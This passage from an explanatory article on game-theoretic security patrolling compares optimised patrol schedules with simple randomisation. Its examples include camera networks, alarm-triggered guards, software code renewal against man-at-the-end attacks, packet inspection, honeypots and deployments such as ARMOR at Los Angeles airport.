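| 2 | 9% | 24.7% |

The most valuable cameras have a Q above 1, and simple randomisation needs 72 processes instead of 46 to protect them equally well. But the 26 extra processes make little difference to a team of 6,000.

Brázdil and colleagues also report that simple randomisation needs about 125% as many processes as the schedule, on average. This seems to conflict with the small gap, but it refers to protection levels up to $270,000. At those levels only the $400,000 cameras need visits, and the schedule uses at most 33 processes. Averaging the ratio over all protection levels up to $270,000 does give about 125%. The same calculation for larger teams gives a more complete picture:

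| Expected damage | Processes with the schedule | Processes with simple randomisation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130,000 | 33 | 54 | 64% |
| $100,000 | 179 | 223 | 25% |
| $88,472 | 6,000 | 6,423 | 7% |
| $50,000 | 25,428 | 35,265 | 39% |
| $30,000 | 35,629 | 61,014 | 71% |

Scheduling therefore helps little with a team of 6,000, because most of its processes watch cameras that get far less than one visit per break-in.

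### What happens if the assumptions are wrong

Errors in the inputs can matter more than the choice between the schedule and simple randomisation. The table shows the lowest expected damage achievable with 6,000 processes when one assumption changes.

| Change | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| None | $88,472 |
| Each image takes 0.11 seconds | $89,552 |
| Stopping a break-in takes 10 seconds' warning | $94,223 |
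| Switching streams takes 0.1 seconds | $94,413 |
| Switching streams takes 1 second | $99,274 |
| Repeated looks at a break-in always give the same result | $120,000 |

The last row tests the assumption that detection errors are independent. In the extreme case, further looks never catch a break-in that the first look missed, so 30% of break-ins at the $400,000 cameras succeed. The expected damage then cannot fall below $120,000. 80 processes are enough to reach that level, and the other 5,920 would not reduce the damage further.

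Real errors are probably somewhere between these extremes. The original plan has to detect 77.9% of break-ins at the most valuable cameras. If the software would miss more than 22.1% of intruders there no matter how many images it checks, no number of processes can reduce the damage to $88,472. An operator can test this by staging break-ins, running the software on many images of each, and counting the break-ins it misses in every image.

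Processing time also has to be nearly constant. Brázdil and colleagues suggest analyzing images in two stages. A quick check, which takes almost the same time for every image, first classifies each one as harmless or potentially dangerous. Those flagged as potentially dangerous then go into a separate queue for slower work, such as searching for a face in a database of suspects, so they do not delay the patrol.

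The model leaves out false alarms, which could overload that queue. The 6,000 processes check 216 million images an hour, so even one false alarm per million images would produce 216 false alarms an hour.

The assumption that switching between cameras takes no time may be the most doubtful one for a network of this size. Connecting to a new stream and waiting for a usable image can take longer than analysing the image. If this delay is 0.1 seconds, each visit takes twice as long, and the 6,000 processes make only as many visits as 3,000 would without it. The operator could avoid the delay by keeping every stream open, but the servers would then have to receive 7.8 million streams at once.

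The analysis speed is an assumption, and the real speed depends on the task and the hardware. Brázdil and colleagues cite a 2016 object detector as evidence that high-end graphics processors could handle hundreds of images a second, and note that searches for faces are slower. An operator should measure the speed of the software the network will use. If an image took 0.01 seconds instead of 0.1, the same 6,000 processes could reduce the expected damage to about $15,500, provided that errors are independent and switching is free. Simple randomisation would leave the expected damage at about $30,700, so faster analysis makes scheduling more valuable.

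### Guards who respond to alarms

Detecting a break-in stops it only if somebody can respond in time. The camera study counts a detection in the last tenth of a second as a success, but a guard who needs two minutes to arrive cannot stop a 20-second break-in. The planner should therefore subtract the response time from the attack length, as in the third row of the table above.

The alarm may also give only a rough location. A camera might show a crowd running away without showing the attacker. Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2015), in *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals*, study one guard who receives such alarms. Each alarm narrows the attack down to a group of targets, and the guard must choose a route through some of them. A route protects a target if the guard reaches the target within its attack length. The guard's best response is usually to choose randomly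 among several routes.

If the system detects every attack and never gives a false alarm, the guard's best plan is to wait at one well-chosen place and respond from there instead of patrolling. An intruder who can see a patrolling guard will wait to attack until the guard is somewhere with poor access to the targets.

Waiting can still be best if the alarm misses some attacks. Let G be the protection from the best waiting place with a perfect alarm, and G₂ the protection from the second-best place. If the alarm misses a share m of attacks, waiting at the best place still gives at least (1 − m)G. A guard who moves around can achieve at most G₂, because the intruder can attack while the guard is somewhere other than the best place. Waiting is therefore best whenever (1 − m)G is greater than G₂. In one of Basilico and colleagues' examples, G is 1 and G₂ is 0.5, so waiting remains best even if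 the alarm misses up to half of attacks.

They also applied the method to the site of Expo 2015, a world's fair in Milan, with about 170 targets and cameras acting as alarms. They estimated the targets' values and the attack lengths from public information. The best place to wait was near the centre, and waiting there remained optimal even when the cameras missed about 30% of attacks.

Finding the best routes is NP-hard in general, but it is much easier along a line or a closed perimeter. On a line, the targets a guard can protect form a single stretch around the starting point, so the planner only needs to consider how far the guard goes in each direction.

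On other maps, waiting can be a serious mistake if the alarm is unreliable. Suppose two equally valuable targets are one step apart, an attack takes two steps, and the alarm misses 30% of attacks. A guard who waits at one target stops only 70% of attacks at the other, while a guard who alternates between them stops every attack. *A Security Game Combining Patrolling and Alarm–Triggered Responses* (Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti, 2016) proves that waiting can be arbitrarily worse than patrolling.

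The method looks for a group of targets that the guard can patrol in a repeating round, returning to each one before an attack on it could finish. The guard therefore stops any attack on these targets even if the alarm fails. The method then calculates the best response to an alarm from each point on the round. A longer round protects more targets from missed attacks, but the guard may be further away when an alarm sounds. In tests with 20 targets, the best version of the method improved on waiting for an alarm by up to about 10% on maps with few connections and 35% on well-connected ones. With 40 or more targets, it found no improvement within an hour.

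The cheapest cameras in the hypothetical network miss 88.5% of break-ins, so the network would be a very unreliable alarm for most of its targets. Guards who rely on it may have to keep patrolling. They would also have to deal with false alarms, which neither model includes.

With several guards, the planner first has to decide how many to hire. In 2017, Basilico, Celli and colleagues, in *Coordinating Multiple Defensive Resources in Patrolling Games with Alarm Systems*, calculated the smallest number that puts every target within reach of at least one guard before an attack there can finish. They then compared three ways to organise the response on random maps with up to 120 targets:

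- A control room draws a combination of routes and sends each guard an order.
- A planner works out all the guards' probabilities together in advance, but each guard draws a route alone.
- Each guard plans and acts alone.

The second arrangement did almost as well as the first, while the third did far worse. Guards can therefore manage without radio contact during an attack if they have a joint plan. These results assume that the alarm detects every attack and never sounds falsely.

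### Choosing where to put the cameras

All these methods take the sensors' positions as given. In June 2026, Bhargav and colleagues published a method for choosing where to put the cameras and how to turn them. It assumes that the intruder picks a path without seeing which way the cameras point. The assumption of independent errors also fits separate cameras with different views better than it fits repeated images from one camera.

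Ten cameras that can each face four ways have more than a million joint settings, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. The method avoids this with the logarithmic score described earlier. Because the cameras' contributions to it add up, each camera can choose its own best direction against the intruder's current mix of paths. The algorithm next gives more weight to the paths that the cameras cover badly, and repeats. The average of the cameras' choices approaches an optimal strategy. (The printed update rule has the wrong sign and would favour well-covered paths, so implementations should reverse it.)

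The method adds one camera at a time, always in the position that raises the score most. Bhargav and colleagues compared this with an exhaustive search in a simulated building with nine rooms, 14 possible positions and 50 intruder paths. For one to five cameras, the method achieved 92% of the best possible score on average and found the best placement in more than half of the cases. Because the score is logarithmic, 92% of the best score could mean, for example, missing 12% of intruders when the best placement misses 10%.

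The evidence for this method comes mainly from these small simulations. Its theoretical guarantee is half the best possible score minus a penalty that grows with the number of cameras. Bhargav and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the penalty and acknowledge that it is very cautious. With two or more cameras, that limit makes the guaranteed score negative, although even a useless placement would score zero.

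## Applying the method to software and network security

In remote software protection, the possible intruder is the customer who runs the program, rather than an outsider. Customers control their own machines, so they can pause, copy and alter the program, perhaps to extract a secret key, skip a licence check or cheat in a game. Security researchers call this a man-at-the-end attack. One defence is for a trusted server to keep replacing parts of the program, so that the attacker has to restart the analysis each time.

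*Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (Abrath, Coppens and colleagues, 2020) describes a working system for Android and Linux. Its tools remove selected pieces of code and data from the program before release. When the running program reaches a missing piece, it downloads that piece from the server. The server can later make the program discard the piece, and the next download can be a version that does the same job with different code.

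### Updates as patrollers

*A security game model for remote software protection* (Basilico, Lanzi and Monga, 2016) treats the choice of updates as a game. The targets are software modules on customers' machines, and the patrollers are the server's update processes. Here p = 1 because an update always interrupts an attack, even though the server does not detect the attack.

Basilico and colleagues use the leader–follower equilibrium because the attacker can observe the update strategy. A customer can log every update that reaches the machine and look for a pattern before starting an attack. The random draws must still stay secret, which is a reason to make them on the server. Abrath and colleagues point out that the program then receives only orders to discard code, whereas an attacker might read or change a rule stored in the program.

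The strategy that Basilico and colleagues calculate is positional, meaning the server chooses the next modules to update based only on the ones it is updating now. This can weaken protection when attack lengths differ, as in the earlier example that needed a six-step clock. The calculation also becomes impractical with many modules and update processes, because the number of possible positions grows quickly.

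### A million modules

Suppose a company has to protect 1,000,000 equally valuable modules. An attack takes 60 minutes, and the server can make 10,000 updates a minute. With a time step of one minute, the upper bound from counting visits is

10,000 × 60 / 1,000,000 = 0.6

The server can therefore interrupt at most 60% of attacks. Interrupting every attack takes 1,000,000/60 updates a minute, or 16,667 after rounding up.

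A clock schedule comes within a fraction of a percentage point of the 60% bound. The server assigns each module a minute of the hour, so about 16,667 modules are due each minute. The server updates a random 10,000 of them. Any 60-minute attack includes exactly one minute in which the attacked module is due, and the server updates it with probability 0.6. If the server instead chose 10,000 of the million modules at random each minute, it would interrupt only 45% of attacks.

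A positional strategy works just as well here. The modules the server is updating are all due in the same minute, so they show which group comes next.

The number of updates a server can send depends partly on their size. One of the modules that Abrath and colleagues tested contains a decryption routine and its key, and is 1.14 megabytes. Sending 10,000 of these a minute would require a bandwidth of 190 megabytes a second.

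Updates also slow down the customer's program. Abrath and colleagues measured the slowdown in a file-compression program, replacing code much more often than in the example above.

| Share of running time spent in replaceable code | Downloaded once | Replaced every 5 seconds | Replaced every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1% slower | 14% slower | 16% slower |
| 50% | 7.1% slower | 63% slower | 74% slower |
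| 100% | 12% slower | 98% slower | 132% slower |

With an update every hour or two, the slowdown should be close to the figures in the first column. The company can also reduce it by leaving the most heavily used code alone, if that code holds no secrets.

### Does an update really restart the attack?

An update does not interrupt an attack if the attacker can keep running the old code. The system that Abrath and colleagues describe requires the program to confirm that it has discarded a piece of code, and the server can treat a missing confirmation as a sign of tampering. A separate check, called remote attestation, tests whether the program is running the new code or an old copy from disk. The method requires a permanent connection, so it suits video streaming better than software that people use offline.

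The attacker must also be unable to reuse what they learned from the old version. In *Remote software protection by orthogonal client replacement*, Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues (2009) call two versions orthogonal if work on one does not help with an attack on the other. Orthogonality depends on human understanding and is hard to measure, so they measure the similarity of the code instead. Their tool scrambles the code, compares it with all earlier versions and moves remaining similar parts to the server where possible. Some parts, such as calls to the operating system, have to stay the same.

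Ceccato and colleagues generated 1,000 versions of the sensitive code in a racing game and in a chat program, each in under an hour. Over a five-year product life, 1,000 versions allow a new one about every two days. The server in the example above updates each module 0.6 times an hour on average, so it would need about 26,000 versions of each over the same period. Ceccato and colleagues expected that far more than 1,000 were possible, but they did not test whether people found the new versions as hard to attack as the first.

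Reusable knowledge is particularly dangerous with a clock schedule. Suppose an attacker who has studied one version needs only 30 minutes to attack the next. Updates to a given module always arrive at the same minute of the hour, so the attacker can start just after that minute and finish half an hour before the next possible update. This reduces protection from 60% to zero. Choosing modules at random each minute would still interrupt 26% of these shorter attacks. A company that is unsure how much attackers can reuse should therefore plan for the shortest plausible attack.

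### Attackers who try again

The main objection to the 60% figure is that it applies to a single attempt. An update does not catch the attacker, who can simply start again on the new version. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92

On average the attacker needs 2.5 attempts, which take 2.5 hours. The table shows how the risk grows and how many updates the server would need to keep it at 10% or less.

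| Attempts | Chance of at least one success with 10,000 updates a minute | Updates a minute needed for a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15,000 |
| 2 | 64% | 15,812 |
| 5 | 92% | 16,320 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 16,492 |

Against a persistent attacker, the server therefore needs nearly the full 16,667 updates a minute. At the full rate, every attempt fails, provided that the assumed attack length is right and each update restarts the attack. Slower updates mainly delay the attacker. A delay of two and a half hours might be enough to protect a live sports broadcast, but not a secret that stays valuable for years.

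Repeated attempts can also change which plan is best. Suppose one update process protects two modules worth 100 and 50, and an attack takes one step. Under the equal-gain rule, the process updates the first module with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, for an expected damage of 33. If the attacker can make five attempts on one chosen module, the expected damage under this plan rises to 87. Updating the first module with probability 0.87 reduces the expected damage to 50. The second module then gets very little protection, but five attempts would almost certainly break it under the original plan too.

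Penalties can make attackers give up sooner. Suppose an attacker gains g from a successful attempt and loses f from an interrupted one. If 60% of attempts are interrupted, each attempt has an expected value of 0.4g − 0.6f, so the attacker should give up if f is more than two-thirds of g. The loss could be wasted labour. Abrath and colleagues count a protection as successful if attackers expect to lose money, even if the attack is technically possible.

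The server can impose a penalty only if it detects the attack. Remote attestation may make detection possible, and the company can then stop supplying code or content to that customer. If half of all interrupted attempts led to a permanent ban, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding would be 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, instead of nearly 100%. But a ban works only if the attacker cannot easily open another account.

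*From physical security to cybersecurity* (Sinha, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) reviews games in which the defender chooses the penalty as well as the inspections. In an audit game, an organisation checks some of its employees' access to private records and decides how severely to punish violations. In the model, harsher punishment deters more violations but also harms the organisation, for example by creating a hostile workplace that lowers productivity.

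Other models cover repeated rounds of attack and defence. Sinha and colleagues describe an online experiment in which people repeatedly played poachers in a park with 25 areas and nine rangers. The model that best predicted their behaviour took account of how their earlier attempts had gone. A defender could use such a model to adjust the plan after each round, but would need data on past attacks, which it cannot collect if its servers do not detect them.

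FlipIt, another well-known model, assumes that attackers eventually compromise every computer system and that the defender must spend effort to detect the breach and recover. The model suits cases where intruders stay hidden and gain more the longer they remain. Sinha and colleagues caution that it is too coarse to show where to use particular defences in a real network.

### Choosing which packets to inspect

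Data crosses a network in units called packets. Inspecting their contents can reveal an attack but slows the network, so the defender has to choose which packets to check and where. Sinha and colleagues describe a 2012 model by Vanek and others, in which an intruder controls one computer and sends malicious packets to other computers that differ in value. The defender commits to inspection rates at different points in the network, and the intruder then chooses which computers to attack.

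Repeated inspection along a route has diminishing returns. If two points on a route each inspect 30% of packets independently, together they check 51%, not 60%. Vanek and others use this property in an algorithm for the zero-sum version of the game. The algorithm's computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and its error stays within a known limit.

The effort needed to protect a computer depends on its traffic, whereas every visit in the basic patrolling model takes the same effort. Suppose server A is worth 10 and receives 200 packets a second, while server B is worth 2 and receives 800. The defender can inspect 200 packets a second, and an attack needs only one malicious packet to succeed, unless the defender inspects that packet. Inspecting a random fifth of all packets leaves an expected damage of 8. Inspecting about 81% of A's packets and about 5% of B's reduces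 it to about 1.9.

But this plan fails if an intruder can use B to reach A without further inspection. An attack on B then causes damage of 12, because both servers are compromised, and the expected damage under the plan is 11.4. The best response is to inspect 8% of A's packets and 23% of B's, even though B is the less valuable server. This reduces the expected damage to 9.2.

The same problem can arise between organisations. Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues (2013) note in *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* that one organisation's weakness can lead to failures at others that work with it. A planner should therefore consider what an intruder could reach from a computer when setting its value.

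### Scanning machines for an infection

Scanning computers for malicious software looks more like patrolling, with each scan counting as a visit. Repeated scans may all miss the same infection, as with repeated images from one camera.

The main difference from patrolling is that infections can spread. Suppose a defender scans a random 10% of a large network every hour and always detects an infection on a scanned machine. If the infection stays on one machine, the defender needs ten hours on average to find it. If it doubles every hour, the defender finds it after about 3.3 hours on average, because there are more infected machines to find, but by then it has reached an average of 7.6 machines. Scanning 20% every hour reduces that average to 4.0 machines.

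The basic model's damage formula assigns a fixed loss to one target, so it cannot describe an intruder who takes control of several machines. Manshaei and colleagues report that researchers commonly model intrusion detection as a stochastic game, in which the state of the system can change, partly at random, after each pair of moves. The state can record which machines the intruder controls, but the number of possible states doubles with each added machine.

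### Where to put decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake computer or other resource that the defender hopes an intruder will attack. It wastes the intruder's time and lets the defender observe the attack. Unlike a patroller, a decoy stays in place and works only if the intruder cannot recognise it.

In a simple case, one valuable server stands among h identical-looking decoys. An intruder tries them in random order, and touching any decoy raises an alarm that ends the attack. The intruder reaches the real server first with probability 1/(h + 1). If losing the server costs $100,000 and each decoy costs $1,000, nine decoys give the lowest total cost, with $10,000 in expected damage and $9,000 for the decoys.

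Real intruders usually have to go through several machines. Sinha and colleagues describe a method by Durkota and others that represents the possible routes as a graph, with each step's cost, benefit and chance of success. The defender chooses how many decoys of each type to add, and the intruder then picks the most profitable route. Even finding the intruder's best route is NP-hard, so the method uses approximate rules.

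### How companies select protections

Besides updates, software companies can choose from many protections, such as scrambling code, blocking debugging tools or moving sensitive calculations to a server. Experts still select these by hand and assess them only after deployment, according to *Automatic selection of protections to mitigate risks against software applications* (Canavese, Regano and colleagues, 2026). There are too few such experts, and smaller companies often cannot afford them.

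Canavese and colleagues present a tool that automates the choice of software protections. The developer marks the sensitive parts of a program, and the tool lists possible attacks on them. It then searches for the best combination of protections, within limits on how much they may slow the program or load the server. The search works like a chess program's, except that the defender makes one move and the attacker makes all the rest. Each attacking move uses one unit of effort and weakens the protection. The tool recommends the combination with the highest score after the most damaging sequence of attacks it finds.

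The owner of a program that generates one-time passwords marked 22 sensitive parts, and the tool recommended 23 protections. For the function that checks the user's PIN, it suggested blocking debuggers and using remote attestation to detect changes to the code.

This approach accounts for repeated attacks, which the basic patrolling model does not. But it is used to choose which protections to install and doesn't schedule module updates, so it complements a patrol schedule and cannot replace one. Its score ranks combinations of protections without giving the probability of a successful attack. Much of the score depends on experts' estimates, which the tool does not yet correct automatically with data from programs in use.

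The tool is a proof of concept, although its code is public and industry experts helped to evaluate it. The update system that Abrath and colleagues built has come closer to practical use. It ran on a company's licence manager and on a library that controls access to films, without noticeably harming the user experience. Professional testers spent months attacking these programs, but only in versions without the updates. The developers later checked that updates would counter the vulnerabilities the testers had found, which is weaker evidence than a new round of attacks.

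Outsiders can learn little about how well commercial products work. In *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process*, Canavese, Regano and colleagues (2020) report that most vendors' licences forbid customers to publish the results of attacks on the products.

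## Testing a patrol plan before relying on it

A schedule that reaches the upper bound on protection can still fail, because the schedule and the bound depend on the same inputs and the same guess about the intruder. A planner can test it in four steps:

1. Recompute the intruder's best attack on the schedule that the patrollers will actually follow.
2. Change each input in turn, keep the schedule as it is, and recompute.
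3. Simulate intruders who are weaker or stronger than the planner assumed.
4. Put simple randomisation through the same tests and compare the results.

### Recomputing the best attack

The first step catches errors in the equations and the software. Brázdil and colleagues represent a clock schedule by one set of visit probabilities for each step of the cycle. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the probabilities of a visit to a target in the steps that an attack covers, the attack succeeds with probability

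(1 − p × m₁) × (1 − p × m₂) × … × (1 − p × m_d)

The planner calculates the probability that an attack succeeds for every target and starting step, multiplies it by the target's value, and takes the highest result. The 0.618 schedule for the three doors has only six attacks to check, and the guard stops each with probability 0.618.

If the schedule depends on the patroller's position or memory, the planner has to repeat the calculation for each position or memory state. If patrollers cover bundles of targets, the planner should take the probabilities from the finished rosters, because a method such as ERASER-C can overstate coverage.

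### Varying the inputs

The 0.618 schedule always leaves a door unchecked at a known time, so it gives no protection if a break-in takes one step instead of two. The table compares this schedule with uniform choice at several attack lengths, without changing either rule.

| Actual attack length | 0.618 schedule | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 0.333 |
| 2 steps | 0.618 | 0.556 |
| 3 steps | 0.618 | 0.704 |
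| 4 steps | 0.854 | 0.802 |

The schedule does no better against a three-step attack than against a two-step one, because three steps may still include only one in which the guard might check door 1. Choosing doors uniformly at random works steadily better as attacks get longer.

If the defender is unsure whether a break-in takes one step or two, uniform choice gives better average protection than the other rule once the chance of a one-step break-in exceeds about 16%. Tossing a coin at each step to decide which rule to follow is a poor compromise. It stops 56.3% of two-step attacks, less than one percentage point more than uniform choice, and 16.7% of one-step attacks, half as many as uniform choice.

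The schedule fails completely only if the intruder knows whether the next step is even or odd. An intruder who had to guess would face a 31% chance of being caught at door 1 or 2, close to the chance under uniform choice.

Other errors matter less here. If each look detects an intruder only 70% of the time, the schedule's protection falls to 0.433, but even a schedule of the same kind designed for that detection rate would achieve only 0.445. If door 3 is actually worth twice as much as the others, the expected damage is 0.764, and adjusting the probabilities would reduce it to 0.5. A planner should try every whole number of steps around the estimated attack length, since protection can drop suddenly from one length to the next.

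### Plans that depend on a tie

The best attack is harder to identify when the plan makes several attacks equally good for the intruder. The strong leader–follower equilibrium assumes that the intruder then picks the one best for the defender.

In June 2026, Bulinski and colleagues showed how often this assumption matters. They call a strong equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best reply to the same leader strategy that leaves the leader worse off. Their theorem covers two-player games with finitely many actions, where the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution. With probability 1, the leader has a single best strategy to commit to, and that strategy is either pure (not randomised) or unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a pure best strategy is stable.

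The proof uses the set of leader strategies against which a given follower reply is best. The leader's payoff is linear on this set, so it is highest at a corner. If the strategy at that corner is randomised and is the leader's only optimal strategy, the corner must also belong to the set for another reply, so the follower is indifferent between the two replies. The tie is harmless only if both replies give the leader the same payoff, which has probability zero when the payoffs are random.

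In the small game from the section on equilibria, the leader can move away from the tie by playing b slightly more often than a:

| Probability of b | Leader's payoff if the follower picks d | What the follower gives up by picking c | What the leader then loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.51 | 2.49 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.20 | 2 |

As supporters of the strong equilibrium argue, in almost all games the leader can get as close as desired to the payoff it predicts by moving slightly away from the tie. But a leader who stays very close to the tie relies on the follower noticing tiny differences. Bulinski and colleagues also show that the loss from an unfavourable reply is rarely negligible. If the leader's payoffs are spread evenly between −W and W, the chance that the leader's best strategy is randomised and has a loss of at most Δ is roughly proportional to Δ/W when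 W is large.

The theorem does not apply directly to most security games, because their payoffs depend only on whether a patroller is at the attacked target, and randomly drawn payoffs almost never have this structure. But the warning still seems sound. ORIGAMI, for instance, makes several targets equally attractive to the intruder by design, and the defender's losses at those targets usually differ. A defender who uses such a plan should calculate the result for the worst tied reply and for replies that are nearly tied. A defender who plans only around their own losses avoids the problem, because this treats the game as zero-sum, and tied replies in a zero-sum game are equally bad for the defender.

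### Intruders who avoid risk

An intruder may also prefer a safe gain to a larger but uncertain one. In November 2026, Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studied games in which both sides can have such preferences. The main example values a random gain X at

−(1/θ) × log(average of e^(−θX))

Here θ measures risk aversion, and a player with θ close to zero cares only about the average. A gain that is 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability is worth 0.5 to a risk-neutral player, 0.469 to one with θ = 1, and 0.373 to one with θ = 5.

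Sinha tested the model on a simulated game between rangers and a poacher in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The game uses 1,592 GPS locations recorded from four collared elephants between 2003 and 2007, grouped into ten targets. Elephants are more likely to be at targets with more records. Two patrols protect the park, and covering a target reduces what is at stake there by 80%. In one version each patrol covers a single target, while in the other the two patrols together can cover up to seven.

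The table shows the probability that the poacher attacks the most likely target, averaged over different levels of risk aversion for the defender.

| Poacher's θ | One target per patrol | Several targets per patrol |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.472 |
| 2 | 0.218 | 0.386 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.268 |

A risk-averse poacher spreads attacks over more targets. When each patrol covers one target, the defender's best response is to concentrate coverage where elephants are most common. In this game, a risk-averse poacher has exactly one best reply to each patrol plan, so the defender does not have to rely on the poacher breaking ties in the defender's favour.

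Sinha then calculated plans from the earliest 70% of the records and tested them on the rest, letting the poacher choose a new best reply. Plans that allowed for risk aversion did essentially no worse for the defender than a risk-neutral plan. The gains were clearest when each patrol covered one target and θ = 5, and were close to zero when patrols could cover several targets.

The experiment uses no data on real poachers. The model also averages over the poacher's random choice of target before it applies the penalty for risk. That makes sense for a gang that sets snares in many places, but a poacher who makes a single attack does not reduce the risk by choosing the target at random.

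### Intruders who make mistakes

Human intruders can also misjudge which target is best. The quantal response model assumes that they choose better targets more often, but not always. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, give the probability of an attack on target i as

q_i = e^(λU_i) / (sum of e^(λU) over all targets)

U is the intruder's expected gain from attacking a target, given that target's coverage, and λ measures how strongly the intruder favors targets with higher U. When λ = 0, the intruder is equally likely to choose any target, and as λ rises, the choice approaches the best reply, which is the target with the highest U. The right λ depends on the unit of payoff, so a value estimated in one game may not suit another.

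In the earlier example with one patroller and targets worth 10, 6, 3 and 1, the intruder expects 3.75, 3.75, 3 and 1 from the four targets under the equal-gain rule. With λ = 1, the intruder attacks them with probabilities of about 39%, 39%, 19% and 3%, and the expected damage is 3.54 instead of 3.75. The best plan against this intruder raises the coverage of the first target from 0.625 to 0.642 and lowers the expected damage by 0.02, to 3.52. But if the intruder makes no mistakes, the damage under that plan is 3.85, which is 0.10 more than under the equal-gain rule.

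The model is more useful when the defender and the intruder value targets differently, because the intruder's mistakes can then hurt the defender. Finding the best plan is a non-convex problem, so a search can get stuck at a plan that no small change improves. Yang and colleagues avoid this by guessing a payoff, checking whether any plan can achieve it, and then raising or lowering the guess. One of their algorithms, PASAQ, also handles limits on which targets a patroller can cover together, and the US Coast Guard's scheduling software uses it.

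The main support for quantal response comes from experiments in which people played the attacker in an online game modelled on Los Angeles airport. According to *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011), plans based on quantal response did better against these players than the leading earlier method. It is less clear how well this result applies to terrorists or professional thieves, who prepare for longer and have more to lose. Data on real attackers are scarce, so estimates of λ are uncertain. Some researchers therefore avoid predicting human choices. If the attacker deviates from his best option, their plans limit the defender's loss according to how much the attacker gives up by deviating.

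### Intruders who learn by watching

A planner can also train a simulated intruder to look for weaknesses. Ward, Bott and colleagues did this for teams of patrol robots in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025). They simulated four patrol methods on three maps with teams of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 robots, and recorded 50 one-hour patrols for each combination. An attack succeeded if no robot visited the chosen place for a set time of 30, 90 or 180 seconds.

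They compared five intruders:

- **Random** picks a place and a time at random.
- **Follower** attacks the first place that a robot leaves, as soon as it leaves.
- **Probabilistic** estimates the chance of success from the current state of the patrol.
- **Learning** trains a small neural network from scratch while watching, and waits until at least half the available time has passed.
- **All-knowing** can foresee every move, including random ones, which no real intruder could do.

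The table shows their success rates, averaged over all the patrols and attack lengths.

| Intruder | 5 minutes available | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| Follower | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Probabilistic | 47% | 51% | 56% |
| Learning | 60% | 71% | 76% |
| All-knowing | 94% | 96% | 97% |

Given five minutes to observe and attack, the learning intruder beat the other realistic intruders. More robots helped the patrol, but the learning intruder still succeeded 44% of the time against 12 robots.

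Surprisingly, the learning intruder did best against the only patrol method designed to be random. It succeeded 74% of the time against robots that moved repeatedly to a random neighbouring place, compared with 64% to 71% against the three methods designed to visit every place often. The random robots sometimes left large areas empty for a long time, and the intruder learned to recognise this. Ward and colleagues conclude that patrols need efficient coverage, even if this makes them somewhat more predictable. This result does not count against the optimised schedules described earlier, because the random robots did not try to balance protection between places.

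Ward and colleagues also recorded three real robots using the random method in an office. In 25 recordings of 20 minutes each, the learning intruder succeeded in 92% of 30-second attacks, 84% of 90-second attacks and 68% of 180-second attacks. The follower succeeded in every 30-second attack but did much worse in the longer ones. Testing a plan against simple intruders as well as sophisticated ones is therefore worthwhile. Simulations can reveal weaknesses, but they cannot replace calculating the best attack, because a better intruder might succeed even if all the simulated ones fail.

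### What deployed systems show

The best-documented deployment is ARMOR, the program that has scheduled checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport since 2007. In *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) used the airport's game models for dog patrols to compare ARMOR with simple randomisation. Six dog teams assigned uniformly at random gave the defender an average payoff of −1.47, while three teams with optimised schedules gave 1.11.

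In *IRIS*, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues tested plans for air marshals using a week of real flights but hypothetical payoffs and numbers of marshals. In the largest test, with 2,571 flights, the defender's payoff was 19% lower with uniform randomisation than with the optimised plan, and 9% lower when probabilities were proportional to the flights' value to an attacker.

These comparisons score every plan with the payoffs used to build the optimised one, and they assume that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. They can show how much optimisation helps if the inputs are right, but not whether the inputs are right. The air marshals' software also uses ERASER-C, so the calculated payoffs may be higher than real rosters could achieve.

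Another test at Los Angeles compared ARMOR with the schedules it replaced. Police had rotated the checkpoints with some random changes, but never used the same checkpoint two days in a row. In simulations, an attacker who watched for 25 to 100 days and looked for simple patterns did more damage under such schedules than under ARMOR's. This is stronger evidence of an improvement, because the real schedules had a pattern that anyone watching could have found.

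Airport police found four drug offences at checkpoints in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, after it was introduced. They also found more violations overall. Jain and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the number of checkpoints varied and many other things may have changed. Drug finds are also a poor measure of protection against terrorists, who choose their targets differently.

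The air marshals evaluated the software themselves, found that it met their requirements, and began a pilot, but they did not publish the details. The US Coast Guard tested its system, PROTECT, in Boston. It reports that PROTECT eliminated patterns found in the old schedules and that high-value sites received more patrols. The evaluation also included a team that studied the patrols from an attacker's point of view.

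The developers had good reasons not to run a long field experiment. Jain and colleagues explain that it would require alternating between the old and new schedules for months while the number of attackers, the number of travellers and world politics stayed the same. Attackers would also respond to the alternation itself, so they would behave differently than they would under either schedule alone.

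Attacks are also too rare for a simple count to show deterrence. If a port is attacked once every 20 years on average and a new patrol plan halves that rate, the chance of ten years without an attack rises from 61% to 78%. Ten quiet years would therefore be weak evidence that the plan works. It would take about 60 years without an attack to rule out the old rate at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, attackers might have gone to another port.

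An agency can learn much more quickly whether patrollers follow the schedule, how often they detect staged attacks, and whether a team of mock attackers can find a gap in the patrols. Jain and colleagues also point out that the airport police kept using ARMOR and chose not to change its schedules, although they could. This is good evidence that the software is practical and the police trust it, but the police had no more direct evidence of deterrence than the developers did.
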